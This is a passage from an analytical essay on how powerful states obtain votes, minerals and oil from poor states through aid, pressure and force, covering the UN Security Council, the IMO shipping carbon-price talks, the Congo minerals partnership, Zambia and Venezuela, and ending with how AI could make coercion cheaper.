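The 170% figure is less reliable than the pattern. Many countries received no American aid in some years, and the main analysis enters those years as $1, so a small first grant counts as a very large percentage increase. When Kuziemko and Werker leave those years out, the increase in the busiest years drops to about 40%, and members appear to receive about 41% less than usual in quiet years.

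"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" estimates that a typical member received an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In important years the figures were $45 million and $8 million. Aid from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which had always had an American director, rose by 63% in those years, while most other UN agencies showed no clear change.

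Kuziemko and Werker cite a standard measure of voting power, based on how often a member's vote would change the result, that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the Council's power and each elected member less than 0.2%. A government planning a war may still pay for elected members' votes it doesn't strictly need, because it may also want broad support to make the war look legitimate.

The study can't show that aid changed anyone's vote, because nobody knows how a member would have voted without the money, and sponsors rarely put forward a resolution they expect to lose. Refusing to support a resolution can be expensive, though. The United States cut aid to Yemen after Yemen declined to support the use of force against Iraq.

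### IMF loans, World Bank projects and slower growth

The same favours appear in lending by institutions where rich countries hold most of the votes. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) found that temporary Council members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Another of their papers, covering up to 314 IMF arrangements between 1992 and 2008, found that Council members faced about 30% fewer conditions. *Development Aid and International Politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans.

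The aid and loans a country receives seem to depend on how it votes in the UN Security Council as well as on whether it has a seat. Using voting records from 1960 to 2015, *Buying Votes and International Organizations* finds that American allies that voted with the United States received more aid directly from Washington. Less friendly countries that did so received IMF loans, which American voters were less likely to notice. Members that voted against the United States received neither the extra aid nor the loans.

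Lighter conditions may suit a government better than its people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, compared elected members with similar countries that were not elected. Over the two-year term and the two years after it, the members' economies shrank by 3.5% relative to the others, and the members became less democratic. The damage was greatest in countries that were not already democracies. Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2018), in *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth*, found that aid promised during a Council term did less for growth than other aid. A donor paying for a vote has little reason to check how the money is spent.

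Poor countries may also struggle to win a Security Council seat to bargain with. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that countries that give more aid are more likely to be elected. Kuziemko and Werker's list of members up to 2001 includes no Pacific island states.

### Recognising Beijing or Taipei

A government can decide which other governments to recognise without holding a seat in any international body. China refuses diplomatic relations with any country that recognises Taiwan, so for decades the two bid against each other for recognition by small states. Nauru switched from Taipei to Beijing in 2002 for a reported $130 million, or about $13,000 per resident. It switched back in 2005 and returned to Beijing in January 2024.

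Larger countries received less per person. When Costa Rica recognised Beijing in 2007, China promised it $130 million in aid, about $30 per resident, and agreed to buy $300 million of its government bonds. Taiwan's foreign minister said Honduras had asked Taiwan for about $2.5 billion before switching recognition to Beijing in March 2023. Honduras replied that it had wanted to refinance its debt and had not asked for a gift.

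These prices depended on China and Taiwan bidding against each other. From 2008 to 2016, when Taiwan's government had better relations with Beijing, the two sides observed an informal truce and did not try to win over each other's diplomatic partners. Gambia broke with Taiwan in 2013, but China did not establish relations with it until 2016, leaving Gambia without ties to either for more than two years.

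China could also punish states that recognised Taiwan. In February 1999, it vetoed an extension of the UN peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, which had recognised Taiwan weeks earlier. China denied that the veto was connected to the recognition.

### The plan to charge ships for their emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) came close to adopting the first global carbon price for an industry, in talks where small states had equal votes. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to cut shipping emissions to net zero by around 2050, but did not agree on how.

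Pacific island states wanted every shipowner to pay at least $150 for each tonne of emissions. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries supported some kind of levy before the decisive meeting in April 2025. One trade association thought the supporters probably had enough votes to win. But China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others opposed a levy, and negotiators preferred a compromise with wider support.

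This compromise, the Net-Zero Framework, would have charged ships only for emissions above certain limits. In 2028 a ship would have had to cut the emissions intensity of its fuel by 4% to meet a lower target and by 17% to meet an upper one. Its owner would have paid $380 for each tonne of emissions above the level allowed by the lower target, and $100 for each tonne between the levels allowed by the two targets.

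Suppose a ship normally emits 10,000 tonnes a year and makes no cuts. It misses the lower target by 400 tonnes, which costs $152,000, and has another 1,300 tonnes between the targets, which cost $130,000. The total of $282,000 comes to about $28 per tonne emitted, less than a fifth of what the islands had asked for.

Researchers at University College London expected the framework to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. If all of it had gone to the least developed countries and small island states, which have roughly 1.2 billion people, it would have come to about $10 per resident a year. These countries would have received much less, because the fund also had to reward ships that used clean fuel, and the researchers thought this alone could cost $12–24 billion a year in the early 2030s.

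The IMO approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 25 abstentions, even though the United States had walked out of the talks. RNZ (2025) reports that Fiji, the Marshall Islands, Palau, the Seychelles, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu abstained because they considered the plan too weak.

Countries with large ship registries had extra influence over whether the rules took effect. Formal adoption needed two-thirds of the votes. The rules would then take effect automatically unless objections came from a third of the parties, or from any group whose flags covered half the world's tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register about 45% of the world's tonnage.

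### How the United States stopped the vote

The IMO planned to adopt the framework in October 2025. That August, four US cabinet members issued a statement opposing it (US Department of Energy, 2025). A week before the vote, the administration listed possible penalties for countries that supported the framework, including port fees, sanctions and shutting ships out of American ports, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

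Nine diplomats told Friedman, Bearak and Smialek that American officials also made threats in private (*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*). The officials reportedly told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. Those interviewed said the officials used the harshest language with small or poor countries that depend on the American economy. Eight European envoys, officials and observers gave a similar account in E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*.

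The administration denied intimidating anyone but agreed that it had derailed the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told AFP in an interview carried by SpaceDaily that he had never experienced such a meeting in his 28 years there.

On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on the framework, and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on postponing the decision for a year. After hours of argument, the IMO took Saudi Arabia's motion first. It passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent. Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which all have large shipping registries for their size, had backed the framework in April but now voted for delay, according to a Climate Home News report carried by Little Bunker (2025).

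The threats can't explain every change of side. China and India also switched to supporting a delay, and Japan and Greece abstained. A State Department official said that some governments had reservations of their own. But if only four countries had voted against the delay instead of for it, the result would have been a 53–53 tie and the motion would have failed. The United States could therefore have decided the outcome by frightening a handful of small states. (The framework's supporters would still have needed two-thirds of the votes to adopt it, which they might not have had.)

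Buying a vote costs money when it succeeds, but a threat costs nothing if the other government gives in. The United States could also carry out these threats with little loss to itself. It loses almost nothing by refusing visas to a small country's diplomats, and a registry whose ships can't enter American ports would soon lose its customers to another flag. The coercion cost in the bargaining test was therefore very low.

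The Marshall Islands had as much to fear from an American port ban as Liberia or Panama, but it spoke in favor of the framework at the next round of talks, in May 2026, according to Sea and Job. Rising seas threaten the country's existence, which may make a threat to its income less persuasive.

### The shipping talks in 2026

In May 2026 the framework remained the main negotiating text, and 55 countries spoke in its favour. But the State Department named Liberia and Panama, along with Saudi Arabia and Argentina, as partners that had helped get rival proposals considered (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). Some of these proposals removed the carbon price.

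By the time the next full meeting opened on 30 November, parts of the industry also wanted an alternative. A coalition of 107 shipping organisations asked governments to combine elements of the competing plans, while the United States still opposed any mandatory price (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*). On 4 December the members postponed adoption for a second time, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

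Countries will now negotiate over a weaker text, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The text starts with one set of targets instead of two and leaves their levels undecided. Shipowners who miss a target could invest in clean shipping projects, and earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. One delegate warned that most of this money would go to profitable projects and reach small islands last. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest.

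Tonga complained that the new text only postpones the main disputes. According to Ship & Bunker's *Pacific Island States Consider Approaching International Judicial Bodies Over NZF Delays* (2026), Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country and others might turn to the law of the sea tribunal or the International Court of Justice. Court opinions can strengthen their legal case, but a court can't set up a fund or charge anyone for fuel.

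### What poor states have won on AI

In 2024 both leading AI powers sought developing countries' support at the UN. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July, both without a vote. Neither resolution committed its sponsor to a sum of money.

Developing countries then helped secure two permanent institutions. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and no more than two of its members may share a nationality. In return, its supporters accepted that the panel may study only non-military AI and that its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

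The United States soon rejected the idea of international control over AI. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the panel's membership and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

Poor states have had similar success, on paper, with autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks on them, with Russia among the three against. The resolution does not prevent governments from building such weapons in the meantime.

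None of these votes appears to have changed how an AI-owning power develops, sells or uses the technology. China supported the panel and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, so developing countries may have rival powers competing for their support. So far China has offered them mainly training and a forum.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. Contributions would be voluntary. The full amount would come to less than 50 cents for each of the nearly seven billion people in those countries.

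### How much a vote can bring in

Kuziemko and Werker estimated extra American aid at $16 million a year, which is about $34 million at today's prices. In a country of 10 million people with an average income of $1,000, that comes to $3.40 per person, or about 0.3% of income.

| | Amount | Share of national income | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra American aid, typical year on the Council | $34m | 0.3% | $3.40 |
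| Extra American aid, important year on the Council | $95m | 0.95% | $9.50 |
| Typical aid for one two-year term, averaged over 30 years | $2.3m a year | 0.02% | $0.23 |
| Lost output if the economy is 3.5% smaller | $350m a year | 3.5% | $35 |

The last row uses Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimate of the loss, which may partly reflect other differences between members and non-members. Even a tenth of that loss would cancel out the aid in a typical year. $34 million would be a large sum for an island of 10,000 people, but such islands don't get elected to the Council.

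AI-owning powers could pay more as their economies grew, but the price of a vote wouldn't necessarily rise, since poor governments would still be competing to sell similar votes. These governments could get more by voting as a bloc, but the October 2025 meeting suggests how easily a power can break up a bloc by approaching its members separately.

A powerful state that expects to lose votes in an international body can also leave it. In 2011 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine. American law then required the United States to stop paying its dues, which were more than a fifth of the agency's budget. The United States has since left, rejoined and announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026. President Trump has also withdrawn the country from the Paris Agreement and begun withdrawing from the UN climate convention that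 underlies the agreement, according to E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*.

Leaving would not have protected American shipowners from the carbon price. Countries that have signed the IMO's conventions can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that break the rules, according to an AFP report on TerraDaily. An American ship would therefore have had to comply in Rotterdam or Singapore, whatever its government thought. That may be why the United States worked so hard to stop the shipping vote, but ignored the Assembly's votes on AI and bypassed the International Seabed Authority by handling mining applications under its own law.

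AI rules would be harder to escape if many countries applied them to services sold in their own markets, as ports apply shipping rules to visiting ships. But companies would lose few sales if they were shut out of a group of poor states whose residents had lost their incomes. These states might also depend on American or Chinese companies for the AI that runs their hospitals and tax offices, and the threat of losing it would probably worry a government more than the loss of a few visas.

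## Minerals exchanged for protection, and access obtained by force or pressure

Some governments need military or diplomatic help more urgently than money. In December 2025 Congo gave American companies first access to some of its mineral deposits, hoping for help against rebels in the east. Zambia faced stronger pressure and rejected reported American proposals to link health funding to copper. American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, and the US government has controlled the country's oil revenue since then.

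### Congo's partnership with the United States

In early 2025 the Rwanda-backed M23 rebels captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in eastern Congo, and Congo's army could not drive them out. On 4 December 2025 Congo and the United States signed a partnership in Washington covering minerals, infrastructure and security.

Under the *Strategic Partnership Agreement*, Congo lists mineral assets and unexplored areas in a "strategic asset reserve" and must offer each project first to American investors, who have three months to make a proposal. Congo then negotiates with them for three months, which it can extend once. After nine months at most, Congo must invite "aligned persons", a defined group that can include Congolese investors. If Congo has accepted nobody after a year, the project goes to a joint committee of five officials from each country. The committee decides by consensus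 and can extend the deadlines.

Congo can reject any offer, but a successful proposal must show how the project will supply the American market. The main text sets no date after which Congo may sell a listed project to a Chinese company instead.

The right of first offer weakens the rival bid by delaying it. Suppose an American company offers 80 for a deposit and a Chinese company would pay 100 a year later. If Congo's government can borrow at 10%, the Chinese offer is worth 91 today, so the government should wait. If the government is so short of cash that it would pay 30% to borrow, the Chinese offer is worth only 77 today, so the government should accept the 80.

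Congo's promises are stronger than those of the United States. Congo "shall grant" American investors the first offer, but the United States only has to "consider the feasibility" of supporting the projects. The two governments also agreed to explore a separate memorandum on security, and nothing in the agreement obliges either of them to spend money. They signed an unpublished security memorandum the same day, according to the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, which suggests that it may promise pressure on Rwanda. The institute considers Rwanda's compliance with existing international law a poor return for committing Congo's critical minerals to one country, but says the United States may be Congo's only hope of achieving it.

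The table shows what had followed by late November 2026. It draws on allAfrica's *Un an après l'accord stratégique avec les États-Unis* (2026), a French radio report, and on AFP's *US targets Africa's critical minerals to counter rivals* (2026).

| | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| List of mineral assets | Congo named the first ones on 5 February, about a month late |
| Tax law for investors | in force from August, ahead of the deadline |
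| Copper for the United States | one trial shipment of 12,000 tonnes |
| Mines | an American company and an Indian partner announced the purchase of Chemaf, an indebted copper and cobalt producer; another American-backed group was negotiating for 40% of two Glencore mines |
| Railway towards the Atlantic | a Portuguese company signed the concession; first results of repair studies due in March 2027 |
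| Inga 3 dam | studies unfinished, construction money not yet raised |
| Security in the east | fighting continued |

The copper shipment equals little more than a day of Congo's output. The joint statement from the two governments' meeting in Paris on 5 November included no figures for money invested or jobs created. The Biden administration had announced a $553 million American loan for the same railway route a year before the partnership, and that loan pays for work in Angola.

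The United States has put some pressure on Rwanda. On 2 November it announced Rwanda's removal from AGOA, a programme that lowers American tariffs on African exports, and it has also sanctioned individuals, according to allAfrica's *Les Etats-Unis, entre diplomatie et quête de minerais* (2026). These measures do little harm to the United States, which might have taken some of them without a minerals deal.

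Congo could meet its side of the agreement by passing a law and publishing a list, but the American side depends on companies that can decline to invest. Jacques Mukena, of the Congolese research institute Ebuteli, told AFP that investors would stay cautious without progress on security. This is a problem for the Congolese government, which hoped American investment would give Washington a reason to provide that security.

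Congo can still set its cobalt quotas, though it must inform the United States of changes, and in November it announced another suspension of exports. It can also leave the partnership, but termination takes effect only five years after notice. The agreement also required Congo to offer investors a renewable ten-year guarantee against tax changes. This limits the obsolescing bargain, since a later government could not simply raise taxes once the mines were built.

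### Zambia's refusal

The United States has long paid for much of Zambia's HIV treatment. In early 2026 Zambian officials publicly rejected reported American proposals that would have tied billions of dollars in health funding to preferential access to the country's copper, according to *Aligning U.S. Critical Minerals Policy with Africa’s Development Agenda* (Lugonzo, 2026).

At $2 billion over five years, the offer would have come to about $18 per resident per year. Newsday reports that Congo accepted a separate health partnership in which the United States promised up to $900 million over five years. That is less than $2 per resident per year.

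Zambia had little leverage. It mines about 4% of the world's copper, so the United States could do without Zambian copper, while Zambia would struggle to replace the medicines. The United States would also save money by carrying out its threat to withhold aid.

Zambia still had reasons to refuse. Health funding usually lasts a few years, but the licence for a large Zambian mine can last 25. Preferential access could also discourage Chinese and other bidders from paying for exploration. If Zambia granted that access in return for one round of aid, it would have less to offer when the next round was negotiated.

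A public refusal can also be a negotiating tactic, since a government that has rejected terms in front of its voters will be embarrassed to accept them later. Zambia could therefore still receive the money on other conditions. Lugonzo notes that the African Union's minerals strategy, adopted in February 2025, encourages governments to negotiate together. Joint negotiation would help most if it stopped the United States from taking the same proposal to a neighbour.

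### Who controls Venezuela's oil

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. They left the rest of his government in place under Delcy Rodríguez, who became interim president. The United States then took control of the country's oil sales.

Venezuelan crude sells on the open market, but buyers pay into an account that the US Treasury manages. Buyers must contact the State Department for the account details, according to OFAC's *Where can I find the account information to make authorized payments*. Venezuelan officials then ask Washington to release the money. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that they had agreed to submit monthly budget requests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela’s Oil Industry*.

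President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14373* (2026) six days after the raid, using a law that gives presidents economic powers in a national emergency. The order protects this money from Venezuela's creditors and, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Safeguards Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026), describes it as Venezuela's sovereign property in American custody. The United States controls future oil sales through an agreement with the interim authorities and through sanctions, which require companies to get US permission to trade.

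A later Venezuelan government could challenge that agreement. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through force that violated the UN Charter. But a court would need jurisdiction over the dispute, and the United States could veto any attempt by the Security Council to enforce a ruling.

For several months the US government published almost nothing about the money. In November it released a report by the accounting firm KPMG, summarised in *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (Lee and Goodman, 2026). Sales of oil, along with a little gold and other goods, brought in $12.26 billion by the end of September, or about $430 per resident. Almost 99% had gone back to Venezuela, mostly through dollar sales to people and businesses via commercial banks. The United States paid about $133 million directly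 to suppliers, including $5 million to a Miami law firm.

The report does not name the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold. Its total is also hard to reconcile with the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, based on tanker movements, that exports were worth $8 billion in the first four months. That would leave only about $4 billion for the next five. The estimate may have been too high, or some exports may not have passed through the account.

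The United States therefore returned nearly all the cash but kept the power to refuse the next request. This left the other government little room to disagree with it, because that government needed US approval to pay salaries.

### The hundred-year oil concession

In August 2026 the United States obtained more lasting access to Venezuelan oil when Rodríguez's government gave a private company, North American Blue Energy Partners (NABEP), rights to 17 oil fields. The fields hold 65 billion barrels of proven reserves, about a fifth of Venezuela's total. The Pentagon receives 35% of the company, and the US government can buy 20% of the output at cost, according to Binkley's *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal, White House fills in some* (2026). The US government also has the right of first refusal on the other 80% and can veto any director, according to CSIS's *Understanding the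 Implications of the U.S.-Venezuela Oil Deal*.

Washington refers to a 100-year concession, while Rodríguez said the agreement would last 25 years, according to JPT's *US and Venezuela Strike Major Oil Deal*. Rodríguez expects Venezuela to receive nearly $19 a barrel, and about $209 billion in total, if oil sells for $65 a barrel, according to S&P Global. Those figures imply about 11 billion barrels, or 20 years of output at the planned rate of 1.5 million barrels a day, which fits a 25-year agreement with a slow start. Those 11 billion barrels are only a sixth of the reserves, so the forecast does not cover what Venezuela would earn from the rest.

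Spread over 25 years, $209 billion comes to just under $300 per resident per year. If a barrel of oil costs $25 to produce and sells for $65, the right to buy a fifth of the output at cost is also worth $8 for every barrel the company pumps.

*The Secret Terms of Trump's Venezuelan Oil Deal* (Brown, Davis and Rotella, 2026) reports that the 18-page agreement makes it hard for future leaders of either country to change or dismantle the company. But Bob McNally, a former White House energy adviser, noted in PBS's *What we know about Trump's deal* that a later American president could withdraw from the deal and that Venezuela has twice thrown out foreign investors. *Pentagon takes stake in Venezuelan oil venture* (bne IntelliNews) reports that one bank's analysts think a change of president in 2028 could endanger the arrangement if Congress never votes on it.

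### Who does the bargaining

These deals are called agreements between countries, but a few people negotiate them. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge described an "international resource privilege", under which other states treat whoever holds effective power in a country as entitled to sell its natural resources, however they gained that power.

Pogge compared seizing a government with robbing a warehouse. A gang that overpowers the warehouse's guards can sell the goods, but its customers don't become the lawful owners. If the gang overpowers a government instead, a company that buys the country's oil from it gets full legal title, which courts around the world will protect. Pogge argued that this power to sell gives people a reason to attempt coups in resource-rich countries and gives rulers money to stay in power without public support.

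The privilege can make a bad deal for the country attractive to its ruler. Suppose one deal earns the country 100 a year but leaves the ruler likely to lose power after three years. Another earns only 60 a year but comes with foreign protection that keeps the ruler in office for ten. If the ruler takes 5% of the income, the first deal is worth 15 to the ruler and the second 30, even though the second earns the country 40 less each year.

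Rodríguez's position resembles the second deal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the interim president has received diplomatic recognition and some sanctions relief in return for economic concessions, and still controls the governing party's factions. Washington left the opposition out of the talks, and more than 400 political prisoners were still in detention in June. UNB's *Trump's Venezuela oil deal* reports that the Venezuelan economist Ricardo Hausmann, a former planning minister, questioned whether a government like this could legitimately make such a long commitment.

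Neema (2026) argues in *Will the U.S.-DRC Strategic Partnership Agreement Endanger U.S. Interests in the DRC?* that Congo's president, Félix Tshisekedi, is drawing Washington into his attempt to win a third term, though the constitution allows only two. But Tshisekedi's personal interest overlaps with his country's more than Rodríguez's does, because many people in eastern Congo also want the rebels gone.

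Venezuela also complicates Pogge's account. The United States stopped recognising Maduro's government in 2019 and used sanctions to restrict its oil sales, even though Maduro held power. It then recognised Rodríguez, who inherited the same state apparatus. To sell oil freely, a ruler therefore needed both power at home and the consent of the United States, which could cut off buyers and banks and was now taking a share of the oil.

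### Botswana's limits on its rulers

Rulers of resource-rich countries are not always free to sell those resources. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. The next year it passed a law that moved mineral rights from the tribes to the national government. The largest early diamond deposit lay in the territory of President Seretse Khama's people, so he gave up a claim that many leaders would have kept. The government later negotiated a half share in the mining company it runs with De Beers, and in 1994 it set up the Pula Fund to save some of the diamond income.

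In *An African Success Story* (2003), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson attribute Botswana's rapid growth largely to institutions that restrained its leaders. These included older tribal assemblies, in which people could criticise a chief. Elections alone may not have been much of a check, since the same party governed for 58 years, but the party handed over power peacefully after losing in 2024.

Institutions like these can win a state better terms as well as make the bargain less corrupt. A president who needs parliament's approval can tell a foreign government that parliament will reject a poor offer. Congo's agreement leaves some room for this, because extra incentives for investors must follow Congolese law, including any parliamentary vote that the law requires.

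Botswana had limits on its rulers' power before the diamond money arrived, and no foreign army threatened to remove its government. If a country discovers minerals when its president's power is unchecked, it would have to persuade the president to accept limits. A Venezuelan parliament could not have stopped the January raid, although an independent one might have made the August concession harder to grant.

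### Why taking territory became rare

A strong power has a reason to pay for minerals only if taking them would cost more. Since 1945 states have rarely gained large territories by force. The political scientist Mark Zacher counted territorial wars since 1648 in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). About 80% of those before 1945 ended with a transfer of land, compared with about 30% afterwards. Zacher attributed the change partly to Western democracies' belief that conquest is wrong. Self-interest also mattered, because territorial wars had become very destructive and land less important to national wealth.

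The last of these reasons may no longer hold in an automated economy. If most of the world's income eventually goes to the owners of natural resources, as Trammell and Patel expect in the very long run, land would again be worth fighting for.

Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole countries have become very rare, but states have kept seizing small pieces of land. They tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, hoping that the victim will accept the loss instead of starting a war, though sometimes the victim fights.

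Some of the assets poor states would still have may be hard to defend. A remote island that generates a 200-mile fishing zone, or a desert with lithium under it, may have hardly any people and no soldiers. An attacker would gain less without recognised title, because other governments could refuse to accept its licences. After Russia declared four Ukrainian regions its own in 2022, the UN General Assembly condemned the annexation by 143 votes to 5, but Russia kept the land it occupied.

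The norm against conquest protects borders, and Venezuela's borders did not change. A count of conquests would therefore omit Venezuela, even though a foreign government now approves its spending. The executive order carefully describes the money as Venezuelan property, which suggests that recognised title still affects how a strong power behaves. Washington may also have found it easier to work through Rodríguez than to govern Venezuela directly.

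### How AI could make coercion cheaper

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces the number of casualties an attacker expects. They think this would also reduce opposition to the war in the attacking country when the opponent is much weaker. Most poor states would be much weaker opponents.

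RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd considered a more extreme possibility in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The first country to develop very capable AI might gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences. They treat this as a risk governments should prepare for, not a forecast. A power with such a weapon could threaten a poor state without moving troops.

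Occupation is a harder problem, as some rough arithmetic shows. American planners have often used a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents. A mining region with five million people would need 100,000 of them. An American soldier in Afghanistan cost roughly $1 million a year, so an all-American force would cost $100 billion a year. (Local police would be much cheaper.)

Congo's cobalt royalty, by comparison, was running at about $425 million a year in early 2026. An occupier that would otherwise buy the cobalt at the market price would save that amount. Even if machines cut the cost of occupation by 99%, to $1 billion, paying the royalty would still be cheaper. The mines' profits would be worth more, but Chinese companies own most of the mines, so taking the profits would mean a conflict with China.

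Occupation becomes more attractive if the mine is automated too, because an occupier would need no local workers and could guard a fenced site instead of policing five million people. It also becomes more attractive if the aim is to keep a mineral from a rival, since control of it might then be worth far more than the royalty.

Venezuela suggests that a powerful state may not need to occupy a country to gain access to its resources. If it can remove the president and frighten the successor, existing officials will keep running the country. The cost of coercion is then the cost of a raid and of repeating the threat. AI could reduce that cost by helping to find leaders, monitor their communications and plan operations.

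Automation could change what rulers get in exchange for their minerals. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation leaders have always needed. A president with an automated army would have less reason to fear a mutiny, but if that army ran on foreign software, the supplier could disable it. A power that owned the AI could then offer protection for minerals and threaten to withdraw it whenever the president asked for a better price.

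### What still makes force expensive

Cheap drones help saboteurs as well as armies. In September 2019 an attack with drones and missiles on two Saudi oil sites briefly stopped about half the country's oil production, or 5% of world supply. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them against bombers at several air bases. A power that seized mines in southern Congo would also have to protect roughly 1,700 kilometres of railway to the Atlantic. Better AI might help the occupier detect attackers, but it could also help the attackers choose targets.

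An occupier may not get privileged access to the resource. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and nearly 4,500 American service members died there. When Iraq auctioned its big oil fields in 2009, Chinese, Russian and Malaysian companies won several of the contracts, which paid low fees. The United States had helped to create an elected government that could sell to others. In Venezuela, it avoided this by taking a stake in the oil company.

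Rival powers make coercion harder only if they are willing to act. According to the White House, Russian and Chinese companies had controlled or operated many of the fields that NABEP received, but neither government fought for them. The rival bids therefore didn't protect Venezuela, as in the bargaining test's example of a buyer that won't defend its purchase. Russia and China are both far from Venezuela, and China might respond differently to a seizure closer to home or to the loss of a mineral its factories can't do without.

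Force also affects later negotiations with other countries. Some governments may sign quickly because they fear the same treatment as Maduro. Others may look for a Chinese security guarantee, or avoid American companies because a commercial dispute could become a military one. The United States is asking Congo's government to rely on a security promise that no court can enforce, which gives Washington some reason to be careful about how it treats weak partners elsewhere.
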